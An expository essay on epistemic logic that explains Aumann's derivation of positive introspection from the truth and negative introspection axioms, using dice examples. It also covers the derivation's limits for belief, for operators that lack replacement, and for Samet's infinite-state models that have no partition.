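# From truth and negative introspection to positive introspection: Aumann's derivation and its limits for belief

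## States, events and the axioms for knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Georg Henrik von Wright began its formal study in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka interpreted it in terms of possible worlds in 1962. Economists and computer scientists now develop it alongside philosophers. One question in the field is about self-knowledge. If a person knows that she does not know something whenever she does not know it, does it follow that she knows that she knows something whenever she does know it?

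The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in *Interactive epistemology I* (1999) that if a person knows only truths, and always knows when she doesn't know something, then she also always knows when she does. The two abilities are therefore linked, though they look independent. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) restates the result in terms of operators on events. The argument is short, but finding out which assumptions it needs takes more care, and the everyday words "know" and "believe" are too loose for that.

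### States and events

A state is a complete way things might be. What a state settles depends on the problem. In decision theory, it often settles only the facts that matter for a choice. Levin (2006) points out in *Knowledge and Equilibrium* that in game theory it sometimes settles everything, including what each person knows and does. Questions about self-knowledge require this richer kind of state, because it must settle both whether a fact is true and whether the person knows it. We write Ω for the set of all states and ω for a single state.

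An event is a set of states, and it holds at the states it contains. For one roll of a die, Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The event "the number is at most three" is {1, 2, 3}, and "the number is even" is {2, 4, 6}. The complement of an event E, written ¬E, contains all the states outside E and corresponds to the word "not". If every state in E is also in F, written E ⊆ F, then F holds whenever E does, so E entails F.

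Logicians more often write sentences than sets. They write the game theorist's KE ⊆ E as Kφ → φ, "if she knows φ, then φ". Aumann's paper is about the relation between these two styles, and he shows that they are in a sense equivalent. An "if … then" sentence that is true at every state corresponds to an inclusion between two events.

### Possibility sets and the operators K and B

Somebody rolls the die out of Ann's sight and truthfully tells her whether the number is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5 or 6. If the number is 1, Ann regards only 1 and 2 as possible. A person's possibility set at ω, written P(ω), is the set of states she regards as possible there. So P(1) = P(2) = {1, 2}, P(3) = P(4) = {3, 4}, and P(5) = P(6) = {5, 6}. These three sets are the cells of a partition of Ω, because they don't overlap and together they cover Ω.

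Ann knows an event at ω when it holds at every state she regards as possible there, or in symbols when P(ω) ⊆ E. Collecting the states where this is so gives a new event, KE, the event that Ann knows E:

KE = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}.

Let E be {1, 2, 3}, the event that the number is at most three. At 1 and 2, Ann's possibility set is {1, 2}, which lies inside E, so she knows E. At 3 and 4, her possibility set is {3, 4}, which includes 4 and so is not inside E. She therefore does not know E at either state, even though E is true at 3. At 5 and 6, her possibility set lies wholly outside E, so she does not know E there either. Hence KE = {1, 2}.

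KE is itself an event, so we can apply K to it again to express knowledge about one's own knowledge. KKE is the event that Ann knows that she knows E. The event that she does not know E is ¬KE = {3, 4, 5, 6}, and the event that she knows that she does not know E is K¬KE. The order of the symbols matters, as Rathke (2026) stresses in *Knowing that you do not know everything*. K¬E is the event that Ann knows E to be false. In the die example K¬E = {5, 6}, because she can rule out every number up to three only at 5 and 6. K¬KE is the larger set {3, 4, 5, 6}, because at 3 and 4 Ann knows that she does not know E but does not know that E is false.

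Belief is defined in the same way. BE is the set of states ω with P(ω) ⊆ E, but P(ω) now contains the states that Ann's beliefs leave open, which need not include the state she is in. Suppose the informant lies when the number is 5 or 6, telling Ann "1 or 2", and she trusts him. Then P(5) and P(6) are both {1, 2}, and for the same E = {1, 2, 3} we get BE = {1, 2, 5, 6}. At 5 and 6 Ann wrongly believes that the number is at most three.

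Belief in this sense is all or nothing. Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets (Extended Abstract)*, calls it qualitative belief to distinguish it from belief measured by probability. He also writes K for it, without assuming that what the person "knows" is true. Because K can stand for either knowledge or belief, a reader has to check which axioms an author imposes.

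### The axioms

**Truth.** If Ann knows that the train has left, then the train has left. In set form, the axiom is KE ⊆ E. Philosophers call an attitude that obeys it factive. The matching property of possibility sets is reflexivity, which means that ω always belongs to P(ω), so Ann never rules out the state she is in. If ω is in P(ω) and Ann knows E at ω, then P(ω) lies inside E, so ω is in E and E is true there. If ω is not in P(ω), the axiom fails, because Ann knows the event P(ω) at ω even though it is false there.

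Under **positive introspection**, if Ann knows that the train has left, she knows that she knows it. In set form, this is KE ⊆ KKE. Philosophers also call it the KK principle. It corresponds to transitivity, which means that if x is possible at ω, and y is possible at x, then y is possible at ω. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) describe an apparent counterexample in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*. A teacher asks a pupil a question that he cannot answer. After some further questions the pupil finds the answer, and apparently he had known it all along without being aware that he did.

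**Negative introspection.** If Ann does not know that the train has left, she knows that she does not know it. In set form, ¬KE ⊆ K¬KE. This axiom holds exactly when P is Euclidean, meaning that if x and y are both possible at ω, then y is possible at x. Suppose P is Euclidean and Ann does not know E at ω. Then some state y in P(ω) lies outside E. By the Euclidean property, y is possible at every state x in P(ω), so she does not know E at any of those states. At ω she therefore knows that she does not know E. Conversely, suppose the property fails, with x and y possible at ω but y not possible at x. Let E contain every state except y. Ann does not know E at ω, because y is possible there. But x is also possible at ω, and at x she knows E. So at ω she does not know that she does not know E.

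People doubt negative introspection more than any other axiom introduced so far. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues observe that a reader who has never heard of Moore's paradox does not know what it is, but they question whether she knew beforehand that she did not know. Levin makes the related point that the axiom requires a person to be aware of all the possible states and to reason from what would have happened in states that did not occur. Hintikka rejected the axiom for knowledge but accepted the other two.

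**Consistency** means that if Ann believes the train has left, she does not also believe that it has not. In set form, this is BE ⊆ ¬B¬E. The matching property is seriality, which means that P(ω) is never empty. An empty set lies inside every event, so a person with an empty possibility set would believe everything, including contradictions. A non-empty set cannot lie inside both E and ¬E. Truth implies consistency, because a possibility set that contains the actual state is not empty.

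**Monotonicity.** If Ann knows that the train left at noon, she knows that it left. In set form, if E ⊆ F then KE ⊆ KF. This axiom requires no special property of possibility sets, because if P(ω) lies inside E and E lies inside F, then P(ω) lies inside F. Every P(ω) also lies inside Ω, so KΩ = Ω, which means that at every state the person knows an event that always holds.

Monotonicity follows from the use of possibility sets, but it is a strong idealisation because it implies that a person knows all the consequences of any event she knows. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of someone who knows today's date, the day of the week and the rules of the calendar. Such a person would already know the weekday of July 26, 5018. Logicians call this problem logical omniscience. Uzquiano's lecture notes, *Epistemic Logic*, offer two ways to accommodate it. K can represent the knowledge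 of an ideal reasoner, or the implicit knowledge of an ordinary one, meaning whatever follows from what she knows, whether or not she has drawn the conclusion.

A modeller can also do without possibility sets by starting from the operator K, which can be any rule that turns events into events, and imposing axioms on it one at a time. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* does this, as does Rathke, who assumes truth and monotonicity but leaves open whether KΩ = Ω, so that a person might not know even that the die landed on some number from 1 to 6. This approach is useful for counting assumptions because monotonicity is a separate assumption.

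| Axiom | Logicians' letter | Set form | Property of possibility sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | T | KE ⊆ E | Reflexive: ω is in P(ω) |
| Positive introspection | 4 | KE ⊆ KKE | Transitive: if x is in P(ω), then P(x) ⊆ P(ω) |
| Negative introspection | 5 | ¬KE ⊆ K¬KE | Euclidean: if x is in P(ω), then P(ω) ⊆ P(x) |
| Consistency | D | BE ⊆ ¬B¬E | Serial: P(ω) is never empty |
| Monotonicity | (follows from K) | if E ⊆ F, then KE ⊆ KF | None needed |

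The table gives transitivity and the Euclidean property in Fukuda's shorter, equivalent form, as inclusions between possibility sets. The letters are historical. Economists have their own names for the first three axioms, which are called the axioms of knowledge, transparency and wisdom in Levin's notes.

### Every state and every event

An axiom holds in a model only if its inclusion holds for every event E, and an inclusion between events is a claim about every state. An axiom therefore fails if its inclusion fails for one event at one state. In the example of the lying informant, everything Ann believes is true when the number is 4 or less. The event {3, 4} also satisfies the truth axiom's inclusion at every state, since she believes it only at 3 and 4. But the truth axiom fails for her beliefs because she believes the event {1, 2, 3} at 5 and 6, where it is false.

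Logicians get the same generality in two steps. They treat an axiom as a scheme, a pattern that any sentence can fill, and they call it valid in a frame (the states together with the possibility sets) if it is true under every assignment of facts to the states. Without the second step, an axiom could count as valid just because no sentence describes an event for which it fails.

"Every event" includes events about the person's own mind. If truth holds for K, it applies both to the event that the number is at most three and to the event that Ann does not know this. So whenever Ann knows that she does not know something, she does in fact not know it.

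### S5 and KD45

S5, the usual logic of knowledge, has the truth axiom and both introspection axioms. KD45, the usual logic of belief, keeps the introspection axioms but replaces truth with consistency. In both logics, the person also knows or believes whatever is valid, and she draws the consequences of what she knows or believes (the K in KD45). These two basic principles follow from using possibility sets.

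By the table, positive introspection gives P(x) ⊆ P(ω) for every x in P(ω), and negative introspection gives the reverse inclusion. Together they make P(x) and P(ω) equal, so at every state a person regards as possible, she would regard exactly the same states as possible. Under S5 the actual state is one of them, and the possibility sets form a partition, as they do when Ann's informant is truthful. Under KD45 the actual state may lie outside P(ω). With the lying informant, Ann's possibility set at 5 is {1, 2}, and it would be the same at 1 and 2, so both introspection properties hold at 5 even though the set excludes the actual number.

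In these models, belief differs from knowledge by lacking the truth axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both Hintikka and the standard textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi treat this as the defining difference. This is a thin account of knowledge, since philosophers usually also require justification or something like it, which the operators don't represent. But it does isolate the feature that Aumann's argument depends on. Many authors list positive introspection among the axioms of S5, although it follows from the others. KD45 has to include it as an axiom, because the derivation can fail when beliefs can be false.

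## An agent whose information is a partition: Aumann's derivation

Aumann gives the derivation briefly in note (iii) to the first section of *Interactive epistemology I*. The article grew out of lecture notes from 1989, and an intermediate version, *Interactive Epistemology* (1995), also included an application to probabilistic beliefs. Aumann says that much of the material was already known. Logicians had the result long before. The system S5 goes back to a 1932 book by C. I. Lewis and C. H. Langford, and one standard list of its axioms includes truth and negative introspection but not positive introspection, which is proved from the others.

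The article represents each person's knowledge by a partition of the states. When Ann's informant is truthful, her knowledge of the die has this form, with cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. She has the same information at 1 and at 2, so if she knows an event E at 1, she also knows it at 2. The same is true within every cell, so if KE, the event that she knows E, holds at one state of a cell, it holds at all of them. She therefore knows KE whenever she knows E, which is positive introspection.

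Aumann's derivation reaches the same conclusion without using cells. It works for any operator K that obeys truth and negative introspection, including some that no partition produces.

### The derivation with events

Take any event E. The derivation applies the truth axiom to the event ¬KE, that Ann does not know E. If she knows that she does not know E, then she does not know it:

K¬KE ⊆ ¬KE.

Negative introspection is the reverse inclusion, ¬KE ⊆ K¬KE. Together they give an equality:

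¬KE = K¬KE.

In words, Ann does not know E if and only if she knows that she does not know it. On the die, with E = {1, 2, 3} again, both sides equal {3, 4, 5, 6}.

Now take the complement of both sides:

KE = ¬K¬KE.

Ann knows E exactly when she does not know that she does not know it. On the die, both sides are {1, 2}.

The equality ¬KE = K¬KE holds for every event, so we may put ¬KE in the place of E:

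¬K¬KE = K¬K¬KE.

In the die example, the left side is {1, 2}. The right side is K{1, 2}, which is also {1, 2} because {1, 2} is a cell.

But ¬K¬KE is the same event as KE, as the complement step showed. Writing KE for it on both sides gives the result:

KE = KKE.

In the die example, this means that {1, 2} = K{1, 2}. The equality combines positive introspection, KE ⊆ KKE, with its converse, KKE ⊆ KE, which already follows from truth.

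Positive introspection concerns what Ann knows, but negative introspection gives her knowledge only of what she does not know. The complement step connects the two by restating her knowing E as a case of not knowing, since she knows E exactly when she does not know the event ¬KE. Negative introspection then applies to her not knowing ¬KE. The derivation therefore uses negative introspection twice, on E and on ¬KE.

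The same pattern appears in possibility sets. Truth means that ω is in P(ω), and negative introspection means that if x is in P(ω), then P(ω) ⊆ P(x). Suppose x is in P(ω). Since ω is in P(ω), negative introspection implies that ω is also in P(x). Applying negative introspection again with ω and x exchanged gives P(x) ⊆ P(ω). This is transitivity, the property that matches positive introspection.

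*Group knowledge and individual introspection* describes a process of reflection in which the two uses come one after the other. There are three states, 1, 2 and 3. At 1 a person regards all three as possible, at 2 she regards 1 and 2 as possible, and at 3 she regards 2 and 3 as possible. She therefore knows {1, 2} only at 2 and {2, 3} only at 3. The only other event she knows is Ω, which she knows at every state. In each round of reflection she works out the set of states at which she does not know a given event, and from then on she knows that set whenever the true state is in it.

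In the first round, she notices at states 1 and 3 that she does not know {1, 2}, so she comes to know {1, 3} at those states. Likewise, she notices at 1 and 2 that she does not know {2, 3}, so she comes to know {1, 2} at those states. Positive introspection still fails after this round. She knows {2, 3} only at 3, so the event that she knows {2, 3} is {3}, and she does not know {3}.

But her new knowledge has changed what she is ignorant of. She now fails to know {1, 2} only at 3 and fails to know {1, 3} only at 2. After a second round, she knows {3} at 3 and {2} at 2, and she then satisfies both introspection axioms. The paper proves that two such rounds always have the same effect as one round of reflecting on her knowledge and ignorance together.

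### Why she always knows Ω

In note (ii), Aumann uses the same two axioms to prove that KΩ = Ω. Start from the empty event ∅, which holds at no state. By truth, K∅ ⊆ ∅, so K∅ is empty and Ann never knows ∅. The event that she does not know it is therefore the whole of Ω. By negative introspection she knows this event wherever it holds:

Ω = ¬K∅ ⊆ K¬K∅ = KΩ.

On the die, no cell lies inside ∅, so ¬K∅ is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and every cell lies inside that.

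Rathke allows for a person who does not always know Ω. If her knowledge obeys truth, it must violate negative introspection. She never knows the impossible event, so the event that she does not know it is Ω. In any state where she does not know Ω, she therefore does not know that she does not know the impossible event.

### Knowledge that does not extend to consequences

Neither argument uses monotonicity, the principle that an agent who knows an event also knows any larger event. This is hard to see when K is defined from possibility sets, because every such operator is monotone. It becomes clear when we start from K alone.

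Suppose a box contains the number 1, 2 or 3, and a lamp is on exactly when the number is 1. Ann sees the lamp. At 1 she knows {1}, at 2 and 3 she knows {2, 3}, and she always knows Ω, but she draws no further conclusions. So K leaves Ω, {1} and {2, 3} as they are and sends every other event to ∅.

Truth holds because KE is the union of the partition cells contained in E, so KE ⊆ E. For the introspection axioms, KE can only be ∅, {1}, {2, 3} or Ω. The complement of each of these four events is also one of the four, and K leaves all of them unchanged, so KE = KKE and ¬KE = K¬KE.

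Monotonicity fails, although Ann's introspection is perfect. The event {1} entails {1, 2}, but at 1 she knows {1} and does not know {1, 2}. She knows that the number is 1 but fails to infer that it is 1 or 2. Since K{1, 2} is empty, the event that she does not know {1, 2} is Ω, which she knows everywhere. So even at 1 she knows that she does not know {1, 2}.

The three-state person in *Group knowledge and individual introspection* ends up in a similar position. After two rounds of reflection she knows {2} at 2, but she still knows {2, 3} only at 3. Reflection has made her knowledge satisfy both introspection axioms, but it has not made her draw the consequences of what she has learned, which the paper treats as a separate operation.

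These examples show that Aumann's derivation does not assume that a person knows everything that follows from what she knows. That assumption is part of logical omniscience, the usual complaint about formal models of knowledge. If she knows only truths and always knows what she does not know, she has positive introspection even if she overlooks most of the consequences of her knowledge.

### How much of the truth axiom is needed

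The derivation uses truth only to establish that K¬KE ⊆ ¬KE. Ann must therefore be right when she takes herself not to know something, but she can be wrong about trains or dice. Given the equality ¬KE = K¬KE, the remaining steps are to take complements, apply the equality with ¬KE in place of E, and substitute.

Samet (2010), in *S5 knowledge without partitions*, makes the equality an axiom and calls it negative introspection. His other axioms are truth and a conjunction axiom, KE ∩ KF = K(E ∩ F), which implies monotonicity. He derives positive introspection from the equality alone, in a footnote, and uses the other axioms to study whether K comes from a partition. The answer depends on which events K is defined for.

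The choice between an inclusion and an equality makes no difference as long as truth is also an axiom, because truth gives the reverse inclusion. Without the truth axiom, the choice matters. The equality can hold for an attitude that is sometimes false, such as Ann's belief about the die when her informant lies about 5 and 6.

Note (ii) requires more than note (iii), because it applies truth to the impossible event. An example with two states, 1 and 2, shows the difference. Let K map {2} to itself and the other three events, ∅, {1} and Ω, to {1}. Then KE is always {1} or {2}. These are complements and K leaves both unchanged, so the equality and positive introspection both hold. But KΩ is {1}, so at 2 the person does not know Ω. Truth fails because K∅ is also {1}, so at 1 she "knows" the impossible event.

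Adding monotonicity to the equality would rule this example out. Every event is a subset of Ω, so KΩ would have to contain both KE and K¬KE. By the equality, K¬KE is the complement of KE, so together they cover every state, and KΩ would have to equal Ω.

### The same derivation in sentences

The last step also assumes that we can replace ¬K¬KE with KE inside another K. This assumption goes unnoticed in the event version because it holds automatically. K assigns an event to each event, and if ¬K¬KE and KE contain the same states, they are the same event. For example, "the number is at most two" and "the number is not greater than two" both describe {1, 2}, and K{1, 2} does not depend on which description we use.

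Sentences, by contrast, can be equivalent without being identical, so a logic of sentences needs a rule, called the replacement of equivalents, that lets us exchange equivalent sentences after K. *Provability interpretation of non-normal modal logics having neighborhood semantics* (2025) states the rule in general form: if A ↔ B is a theorem, then so is □A ↔ □B, where □ stands for any operator of the same kind as K.

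Most logics of knowledge derive replacement from two stronger principles. Necessitation is the rule that if a sentence is a theorem, so is the sentence that she knows it. Distributivity is the axiom K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), which means that if she knows a conditional and its first part, she knows its second part. If φ ↔ ψ is a theorem, necessitation gives K(φ → ψ), distributivity then gives Kφ → Kψ, and the converse follows in the same way. Aumann's rules also give replacement in his own sentence version, Proposition 8.1 of the article.

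Naumov and Pavlova (2025) give a full proof of this kind for positive introspection in an appendix to *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*. The paper is about one agent's awareness of another, but its axioms for ordinary knowledge are truth, negative introspection and distributivity. The proof has the following steps.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K¬Kφ → ¬Kφ | Truth, applied to ¬Kφ |
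| 2 | Kφ → ¬K¬Kφ | Contraposition of line 1 |
| 3 | ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬Kφ | Negative introspection, applied to ¬Kφ |
| 4 | Kφ → K¬K¬Kφ | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ | Contraposition of negative introspection for φ |
| 6 | K(¬K¬Kφ → Kφ) | Necessitation, applied to line 5 |
| 7 | K¬K¬Kφ → KKφ | Distributivity, applied to line 6 |
| 8 | Kφ → KKφ | Lines 4 and 7 |

Contraposition turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A". Lines 2 and 5 together correspond to the complement step for events, and lines 6 and 7 make the exchange inside K.

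Line 5 is negative introspection in another form, and in line 6 Ann knows it. She must know that if she does not know that she does not know φ, then she knows φ. It is not enough for this to be true of her. The event version leaves this requirement implicit. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* cites a related 2015 result by Grabiszewski that an agent who violates an introspection axiom does not know whether she satisfies it.

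The proof can use the replacement rule in place of necessitation and distributivity. *From Non-normality to Paranormality* (2026) studies a logic called E, which has ordinary propositional reasoning and the replacement rule but neither necessitation nor distributivity. If we add truth and negative introspection to E, we can derive lines 1 to 5 as before. Lines 2 and 5 make Kφ and ¬K¬Kφ equivalent, so the replacement rule makes KKφ and K¬K¬Kφ equivalent, and line 8 follows from line 4.

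Necessitation then follows by the argument of note (ii). Let ⊥ be a contradiction. She does not know ⊥, by truth, so ¬K⊥ is a theorem. K¬K⊥ is then a theorem by negative introspection. Any theorem φ is equivalent to ¬K⊥, so we can replace ¬K⊥ with φ to get Kφ.

Distributivity can fail, as it does for Ann with her lamp. At 1 she knows {1}, and she knows that if the number is 1 then it is 1 or 2, because that conditional holds at every state and so expresses Ω. But she does not know {1, 2}. Models of this kind are called neighbourhood models, and Scott and Montague developed them independently. A neighbourhood model lists the events that the agent knows at each state, and the list need not satisfy any condition.

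### An agent who knows only sentences about her ignorance

An agent who knows exactly the true sentences of the form "I do not know that …" shows that replacement is necessary. In symbols, Kφ is true exactly when φ is true and has the form ¬Kψ for some sentence ψ. Once we fix the ordinary facts, this rule determines whether each sentence is true, because the truth of Kφ depends only on φ, which is shorter.

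The truth axiom holds because she knows only true sentences. Negative introspection also holds, because if she does not know φ, then ¬Kφ is a true sentence of the right form, so she knows it.

Positive introspection fails. Let p be the sentence "the train has left". She does not know p, whether or not it is true, because it does not have the form ¬Kψ. Therefore ¬Kp is true, and she knows it because it does have that form. Positive introspection would require her to know K¬Kp as well. That sentence is true, but she does not know it because it begins with K and not with ¬K.

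Substituting ¬Kp for φ shows exactly which line of the proof fails. Lines 1 to 5 hold for this agent. Kφ is true, so ¬Kφ is false and she does not know ¬Kφ. So ¬K¬Kφ is true and has the right form, and she therefore knows it, as line 4 requires.

Line 6, which states that she knows a conditional, is false because she knows no conditionals. Line 7 is also false, because she knows ¬K¬Kφ and does not know Kφ. Necessitation is the rule that fails, since distributivity holds for her trivially because its antecedent, K(φ → ψ), is never true. In the shorter proof from E, the replacement rule fails, because Kφ and ¬K¬Kφ are provably equivalent and she knows only the one that begins with ¬K.

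Note (ii) fails for her at the corresponding point. She knows ¬K⊥ but not p → p. Both sentences are true whatever the facts are, so both describe the event Ω. No operator on events can represent her, because she would have to both know Ω and not know it.

This agent is artificial, but logics in which classically equivalent sentences can express different propositions have other uses. In the logics of *Reasoning about proof and knowledge* (2017), φ and ¬¬φ generally express different propositions, so their classical equivalence does not by itself permit us to exchange them after K.

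The result stays the same if we replace this crude agent, who reacts to the first two symbols of a sentence, with one who is less sensitive to wording. Let her know every true sentence that is equivalent to one of the form ¬Kψ by propositional logic alone, which treats each sentence beginning with K as an unanalysed unit. She now knows ¬¬¬Kp whenever she knows ¬Kp, and in general she never distinguishes between propositionally equivalent sentences. Truth and negative introspection still hold, for the same reasons as before.

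Positive introspection still fails at K¬Kp. In propositional logic that sentence is a single unit, which is not equivalent to the negation of any unit. Truth and negative introspection together make K¬Kp equivalent to ¬Kp. So the replacement rule has to cover equivalences that depend on the axioms about the agent's own knowledge, as well as those of ordinary logic.

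## An agent with infinitely many states: when the axioms do not give a partition

A partition always gives a knowledge operator that obeys truth and both introspection axioms. Whether an operator that obeys those axioms must come from a partition depends on which sets of states count as events. Aumann's Proposition 1.6 shows that if every set of states is an event and K is monotone, a partition always exists. Samet found agents who satisfy the same axioms but have no partition. They have infinitely many states, and only some sets of those states are events.

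### Recovering the cells from K

Aumann starts from K and has to find the cells. For each state ω he defines

I(ω) = ¬K¬{ω}.

The event ¬{ω} is that the actual state is not ω, so I(ω) contains the states at which Ann cannot rule ω out. On the die, with cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, she knows ¬{1} only at 3, 4, 5 and 6, so I(1) is {1, 2}, the cell that contains 1.

This works in general, given truth, negative introspection and monotonicity. By truth, Ann never rules out the actual state, so ω is always in I(ω). Also, I(ω) has the form ¬KE, so by the equality ¬KE = K¬KE from Aumann's derivation, she knows I(ω) at every state in it.

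Suppose s is not in I(t). Then I(t) lies inside ¬{s}. Ann knows I(t) at every state in I(t), so by monotonicity she knows ¬{s} at those states, and none of them is in I(s). So if I(s) and I(t) overlap, s is in I(t) and t is in I(s).

Overlapping sets are identical. Suppose I(s) and I(t) overlap, and let y be any state in I(s). I(y) and I(s) share y, so s is in I(y). Since I(s) and I(t) overlap, s is also in I(t). I(y) and I(t) therefore share s, so y is in I(t). Hence I(s) ⊆ I(t), and the reverse inclusion follows in the same way. The sets I(ω) therefore form a partition.

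We still have to check that K can be recovered from the partition, meaning that Ann knows E at ω exactly when I(ω) ⊆ E. If I(ω) ⊆ E, she knows I(ω) at ω and so knows E by monotonicity. If some y in I(ω) lies outside E, she does not know E at ω. If she did, she would also know ¬{y} there, and ω would not be in I(y). But I(y) and I(ω) both contain y, so they are the same cell, and ω is in I(y).

Unlike Aumann's derivation, this construction needs monotonicity. No partition represents Ann's knowledge in the lamp example, because she knows {1} without knowing {1, 2}. The construction also applies K to ¬{ω}, so ¬{ω} must be an event for every ω.

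### Knowing a number only by its remainders

Samet gives two reasons for not treating every set of states as an event. First, if events must match sentences of finite length, there can be only countably many events, but an infinite set of states has uncountably many subsets. Second, a modeller who adds probabilities sometimes has to define them on a smaller collection of sets. Samet therefore requires only that the events form an algebra, which means that Ω is an event and that complements and intersections of events are events.

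In one of his examples the states are the integers. The arithmetic progressions that run to infinity in both directions include {…, −4, −1, 2, 5, 8, …}, the integers that leave remainder 2 on division by 3. Finite unions of such progressions, together with the empty set, form an algebra, whose members we call periodic events. A larger algebra contains the periodic events, the event "positive", {1, 2, 3, …}, and everything produced from them by complements and intersections. Each event X in the larger algebra matches a periodic event E on the positive integers and a periodic event F, possibly the same, on the rest.

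Let KX be the largest periodic event inside X, which is always E ∩ F. Suppose a periodic event H inside X contained some integer n outside F. H and F have a common period, so repeatedly subtracting that period from n would give integers below zero that are in H and outside F. But X contains no such integers, so H lies inside F. The same argument with addition shows that H lies inside E.

This K could describe what Ann knows when somebody has written down an integer and she can learn its remainder on division by any number she chooses. She knows an event if some remainder guarantees it. If the integer is 4, she knows that it is positive or even, because it leaves remainder 0 on division by 2. If the integer is 5, "positive or even" is still true, but she does not know it.

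All of Samet's axioms hold. Truth holds because KX lies inside X. Conjunction holds because the largest periodic event inside X ∩ Y is KX ∩ KY. Negative introspection holds because ¬KX is periodic, so K leaves it unchanged. But K("positive") is empty, because every progression includes negative numbers and so no remainder is enough to establish that a number is positive.

Suppose a partition gave this K. Ann would then know the same events at any two states in the same cell. But she knows different events at any two different integers, because they leave different remainders when divided by any number larger than the distance between them. For example, at 5 she knows that the number leaves remainder 5 on division by 1,000, and at 7 she does not. Every cell would therefore contain a single integer, and at 5 Ann would know that the number is positive, because the cell {5} lies inside "positive".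 But K("positive") is empty, so no partition gives K.

Possibility sets of any other shape fail too. P(5) would have to lie inside each of the infinitely many events that Ann knows at 5, and 5 is the only integer that belongs to all of them. So P(5) would be {5} or empty, and either way she would know that the number is positive. She does not know this, because the conjunction axiom lets her combine only finitely many of those events at a time, and finitely many remainders always leave some negative numbers open.

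Samet's other example has the same structure. The states are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and we can picture an agent able to inspect any finite number of entries. She never knows whether the sequence contains only finitely many 1s.

Aumann's construction cannot begin in the integer case, because {5} is not an event and K¬{5} is undefined. Making every set of integers an event, while keeping the rule about remainders, would break negative introspection. Ann would know ¬{5}, that the number is not 5, at every integer except 5, since some remainder distinguishes each of the others from 5. The event that she does not know ¬{5} would be {5}, which contains no progression, so she would never know it. At 5, then, she would not know ¬{5} and would not know that she did not know it. No other extension works either, because Samet proves that K extends to all sets of states, with the axioms intact,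 only if it came from a partition.

### When a partition exists

Samet calls the collection of events of the form KE that hold at ω the ken at ω. K comes from a partition exactly when, for every state ω and every event A, if A overlaps every event in the ken at ω, then A contains a state with the same ken as ω. In other words, if nothing Ann knows rules A out, then A must contain a state in which she knows exactly what she knows in the actual one. The integers violate this condition at 5, because "not positive" overlaps every periodic event that contains 5, but no other integer has the same ken as 5.

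The condition always holds if there are only finitely many events. The ken at ω is then finite, so the intersection of all its members is also a member. That intersection is the set of states with the same ken as ω. An event that overlaps every member of the ken therefore overlaps this set.

When every set of states is an event, the condition holds for a different reason. Let M be the set of states with the same ken as ω. Any state outside M lies outside some event E in the ken of ω. Ann knows ¬E at that state, because K leaves both E and its complement unchanged, and by monotonicity she also knows ¬M. So she knows ¬M wherever ¬M holds, and by negative introspection she knows M wherever M holds. So M is in the ken of ω, and the condition follows as before. This argument works only if M is an event, and {5} is not an event.

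Adding states can also restore a partition. Samet proves that every operator of this kind has a structural copy, with the same relations between events and the same K, that comes from a partition. For the integers, we can build such a copy by replacing each integer n with two states, n⁺ and n⁻, which both have all the remainders of n. An event with pattern E among the positive integers and F among the rest holds at n⁺ when n is in E and at n⁻ when n is in F. "Positive" holds at every n⁺ and at no n⁻, and the cells are the pairs {n⁺, n⁻}. At 5⁺ Ann cannot rule out 5⁻, so she does not know that the number is positive. The original model has no state that shares every remainder with 5 but is not positive.

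The two models agree on everything the events express, so no further axiom could separate them. Samet concludes more generally that no logic singles out the partition models among all models of this type. Any axiom valid in every partition model is a theorem of S5, and S5 holds for Ann and her remainders.

Aumann's derivation also works for her, so positive introspection follows from the axioms even where no partition exists. The derivation applies K only to events such as KE and ¬KE, which belong to the algebra whenever E does. In this example KX is periodic, so KKX = KX. The shorter argument from cells does not apply to her because she has no cells.

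A collection of events can represent her knowledge instead. The periodic events are those she knows whenever they hold, and KX is the largest of them inside X. Fukuda (2019), in *Epistemic foundations for set-algebraic representations of knowledge*, shows that such a representation exists exactly when an agent knows only truths, knows the consequences of what she knows, and has positive introspection. In the setting used for probability, adding negative introspection makes the collection a sigma-algebra, which is closed under complements and countable unions.

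### From facts about trains to facts about knowledge

The axioms also apply to infinitely many propositions. Even a single fact, such as that the train has left, generates the propositions that Ann knows it, that she knows that she knows it, that she does not know that she knows it, and so on. Tsakas (2008), in *Essays on Epistemology and Evolutionary Game Theory*, identifies this as the main difficulty in testing whether somebody satisfies negative introspection. In joint work with Olivier Gossner, he shows that, under certain positive conditions, testing the axiom on primitive propositions is enough.

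Gossner and Tsakas (2011), in *Reasoning-based introspection*, prove more generally that when an agent reasons by standard inference rules, truth and introspection hold for all propositions if they hold for those that are not about knowledge.

One case illustrates how reasoning can do this. Suppose Ann satisfies negative introspection about the train, and suppose she "knows" that she knows it has left when in fact she does not. By negative introspection she also knows that she does not know it, so she knows a contradiction. An agent who draws every consequence of a contradiction knows everything, including that the train has left, contrary to our assumption. So whenever she knows that she knows it has left, she does know it, and truth extends from the train to her knowledge of the train.

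The result makes the axioms more plausible for good reasoners, because we don't have to assume separately that Ann is right about her tenth-order knowledge. But it holds only for an agent who draws the consequences of what she knows.

### What Ann has to know about the partition

To work out KKE in a partition model, we check which cells are contained in the event KE, which we can do because we wrote the cells down. Must Ann also know the cells for KKE to mean that she knows that she knows E? Game theorists have mostly argued about the two-person version of this question, in which Ann may not know how Bob gets his information.

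Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, gives an example with a number from 1 to 6, where Ann's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, and Bob's are {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. Bob knows that the number is at most 4 exactly when it is 1, 2 or 3. If the number is 1, Ann knows that it is at most 3. "The number is at most 3" and "Bob knows that the number is at most 4" are the same set of states, so in the model Ann also knows that Bob knows the number is at most 4. Intuitively, she could infer the second from the first only if she knew Bob's partition.

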